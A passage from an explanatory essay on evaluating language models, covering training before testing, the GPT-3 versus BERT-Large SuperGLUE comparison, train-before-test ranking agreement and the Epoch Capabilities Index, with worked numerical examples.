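nost preferred to train a model on the task before testing it, so that correct answers bring a reward, like a mouse's food at the end of a maze. Nost called this "ecological evaluation". The tester can adjust all the weights, add a small trainable component on top of a fixed model, or make the model part of a larger program that learns to play a text-based game.

One objection is that training might create a new ability. Nost replied that training only a network's bias terms works about as well as training the whole network. Bias terms are a small set of numbers that make existing patterns in the network more or less prominent, so adjusting them should mostly bring out what the model already knows. This is suggestive, but even a small share of the weights can store part of a solution, as Yun and colleagues acknowledged about LLaMA 2's embedding layer.

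Nost's main example was the GPT-3 paper's comparison with BERT-Large, the much smaller fine-tuned model. It used SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and gave GPT-3 32 demonstrations per task. These are the accuracy scores on seven of them, with the approximate size of the training set that BERT-Large used:

| Test | Training examples for BERT-Large | BERT-Large, fine-tuned (%) | GPT-3, 32 demonstrations (%) |
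|---|---|---|---|
| CB (does a text commit its writer to a claim?) | 250 | 83.6 | 75.6 |
| COPA (choose a cause or effect) | 400 | 70.6 | 92.0 |
| WSC (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 554 | 64.6 | 80.1 |
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 2,500 | 71.7 | 69.0 |
| WiC (does a word have the same meaning twice?) | 6,000 | 69.6 | 49.4 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 9,400 | 77.4 | 76.4 |
| ReCoRD (fill a gap in a news summary) | 101,000 | 71.3 | 90.2 |

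On the whole collection, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 and BERT-Large 69.0. To nost, this meant that either GPT-3 had hidden ability or its extra size had achieved little. If it had hidden ability, the reported average came from test conditions that kept it from performing nearly as well as it could.

The differences on individual tasks were large and went in both directions. GPT-3 scored about 20 points higher than BERT-Large on COPA and ReCoRD but 20 points lower on WiC, partly because of a poor prompt. Nost thought that the fine-tuned models often hadn't seen many more examples than GPT-3. That is fair for CB, where BERT-Large had 250, but on ReCoRD BERT-Large had about 3,000 times as many examples as GPT-3 and still did much worse. GPT-3 could therefore clearly do some things that the smaller model couldn't, and the comparison reflects less badly on it than the two averages suggest.

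Nost had written that nobody knew which of the two explanations was right. An addendum from November 2021 said this was wrong and cited a method called P-tuning. P-tuning puts lists of numbers in the prompt and trains them on labelled examples, rather than searching for good words to use there. With this method, GPT-style models matched BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE. GPT models had seemed worse at such tests largely because ordinary prompts didn't bring out what they could do.

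Nost knew of no comparable result for a model as large as GPT-3, but one had appeared that June in *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues' paper on more efficient ways to fine-tune large models. *LoRA* reports that fine-tuning raised GPT-3's accuracy on RTE from the few-shot score of 69.0% to 85.4%, well above BERT-Large. At least on this task, nost's first explanation was the better one, since GPT-3's few-shot score had greatly understated what it could do after training.

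### Equal training for every model

Ecological evaluation can be used to compare models when every model gets the same training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave models the same fine-tuning to remove the advantage that newer models had gained from practising the test task. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt extended the idea in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025). For each of 24 benchmarks, they fine-tuned 61 models on the training set, tested them on the test set, and compared the results with those of ordinary testing.

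They wanted to know whether different benchmarks would rank the models in the same order. A standard measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of models:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Four models form six pairs. If two benchmarks rank five of the pairs in the same order and one in the opposite order, tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

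In ordinary testing, benchmarks often ranked models differently, even when they measured similar skills. When the models were given equal training before testing, agreement rose across all the benchmarks. Within single model families, where ordinary rankings could conflict strongly, agreement became almost perfect. Equal training also made the table of scores simpler, so that one number for each model and one for each benchmark were nearly enough to reproduce it. This suggests that a single underlying quality accounted for most of the differences between models.

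This is strong evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the conflict between ordinary rankings. Zhang and colleagues also found that a base model's perplexity before the fine-tuning predicted its scores afterwards. This is evidence against the possibility that the fine-tuning produced the agreement artificially, for example by making all the models answer in the same style. Models that were better at predicting text had more potential, but ordinary testing had obscured the connection.

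The method normally needs a training set for every benchmark, and many newer tests don't have one. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) presents a version that uses reinforcement learning during the test and needs no separate training data. GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, ranked models differently under ordinary testing, but the two rankings were much closer after this training. Rankings that already agreed continued to do so. Adapting a model during a test risks fitting it to those particular questions, so the paper also includes checks on held-out test sets. Outsiders still can't apply either version to commercial models unless the developer lets them adjust the weights.

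As a test of few-shot ability, the method has the same weakness as any fine-tuning, because it removes differences in how quickly models pick up a task. Suppose that model P scores 80% with five demonstrations and 85% after training on 10,000 examples, while model Q scores 45% and 90%. Training before testing ranks Q higher, which is the right result for a company that plans to train the model on its own data. P is the better choice for somebody who has five examples and doesn't want to train a model. Equal training also removes differences in format skills and earlier practice, as Bean and colleagues recommend. Zhang and colleagues describe what remains as a model's potential.

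Which of these qualities matters more depends on how people use models. In 2020, nostalgebraist expected that practitioners would always prefer fine-tuning, because spending a few days preparing a dataset usually gave better results than writing a prompt. Most people now use models through prompts alone, so a ranking by potential may not match their experience.

### One score from many benchmarks

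A composite index leaves the models as they are and looks for a common quality in their existing scores. A simple average won't do, because developers test their models on different benchmarks, and a model that has taken only easy tests would come out too high. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, uses a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in 2025. It resembles the way exam boards compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which determines how sharply scores rise around that difficulty:

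expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. A program finds the combination of capabilities, difficulties and slopes whose expected scores are closest overall to the published scores.

In this small example, the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and the hard one has a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2:

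| Model | Capability | Easy benchmark (%) | Hard benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 73 | 2 |
| Y | 3.0 | 95 | 50 |
| Z | 3.5 | not tested (97 expected) | 73 |

X scored 73% on the easy benchmark, the only one where it did reasonably well, while Z scored 73% on the hard benchmark, the only one it was tested on. The program therefore estimates a much higher capability for Z, and the formula predicts that Z would score 97% on the easy benchmark. The program can put the two benchmarks on the same scale because models such as Y were tested on both.

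The units are arbitrary, since adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its table puts GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.1 (uncertainty range 153.0 to 157.2) and GPT-5.3 Codex at 156.2 (153.7 to 159.7). These ranges overlap so much that it is uncertain which model ranks higher. The table puts o3 at 147.1, slightly below the 149 in Lorica's comparison, perhaps because Epoch AI recalculates all the scores when it adds new models and benchmarks.

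A ten-point rise doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of understanding, just as a ten-point rise in IQ doesn't. The formula also assumes that models differ along a single dimension. A single capability could fit Inkling 2 Small's high score on ARC-AGI-2 and very low score on ARC-AGI-3 if ARC-AGI-3 were harder, but it couldn't show that the model's abilities are uneven.

### What the common quality might be

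Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so one number can summarise them fairly well. General understanding would produce this pattern, but so would similar training. Most leading developers now train their models extensively in mathematics, programming and long reasoning, and those with the most computation can do more of all three. Similarly, pupils at well-funded schools may get better marks in both French and chemistry because they had good teachers in both, even if no single talent connects the two subjects.

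The timing of progress suggests that training methods strongly influence the index. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024 and was still active in late 2026, nostalgebraist observes that the best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. That acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same one-off boost from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. If so, the index rose quickly when developers adopted this kind of training, even where pretraining loss had barely changed.

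That practice may well have made the models better in general. One way to check is to use a test that developers have not concentrated on. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of progress and found none in the one based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning programs with five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on work under such tight limits. One benchmark isn't enough to settle the matter, but the result fits the view that part of the index's recent rise came from practice at the kinds of work most benchmarks contain.

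Zhang and colleagues' results are evidence against the view that the common quality comes mainly from unequal practice at particular tests. If it did, giving every model the same practice should have weakened it, but a single quality then explained the scores even better than before. Its connection with perplexity also suggests that it is related to how well the base model learned language. However, the experiment equalised only the last stage of training. A model that had seen more and better text in pretraining would still be ahead on every test, and a statistical analysis of scores can't show whether it had acquired one general ability or many separate ones.

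Combining benchmarks also can't correct faults they share. Suppose a model's score on each of 40 benchmarks is off by about 5 points. If the errors are unrelated, they largely cancel out, and the average is off by about 0.8 points (5 ÷ √40). If all 40 scores are off in the same direction, for example because the benchmarks reward familiarity with exam questions, the average is still off by about 5. Combining scores also doesn't fix poorly defined targets, which Bean and colleagues found in many of the benchmarks they reviewed.

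An index could be better evidence of few-shot ability if its makers included only tasks with newly invented rules, gave every model the same few demonstrations, and counted each model's gain over its score without them. If the models that gained most on one kind of rule also tended to gain most on many others, that would be a good reason to treat few-shot ability as a general quality of a model. Otherwise, a model's skill at learning grid puzzles from examples would be weak evidence of how well it could learn an unfamiliar code or grammar.
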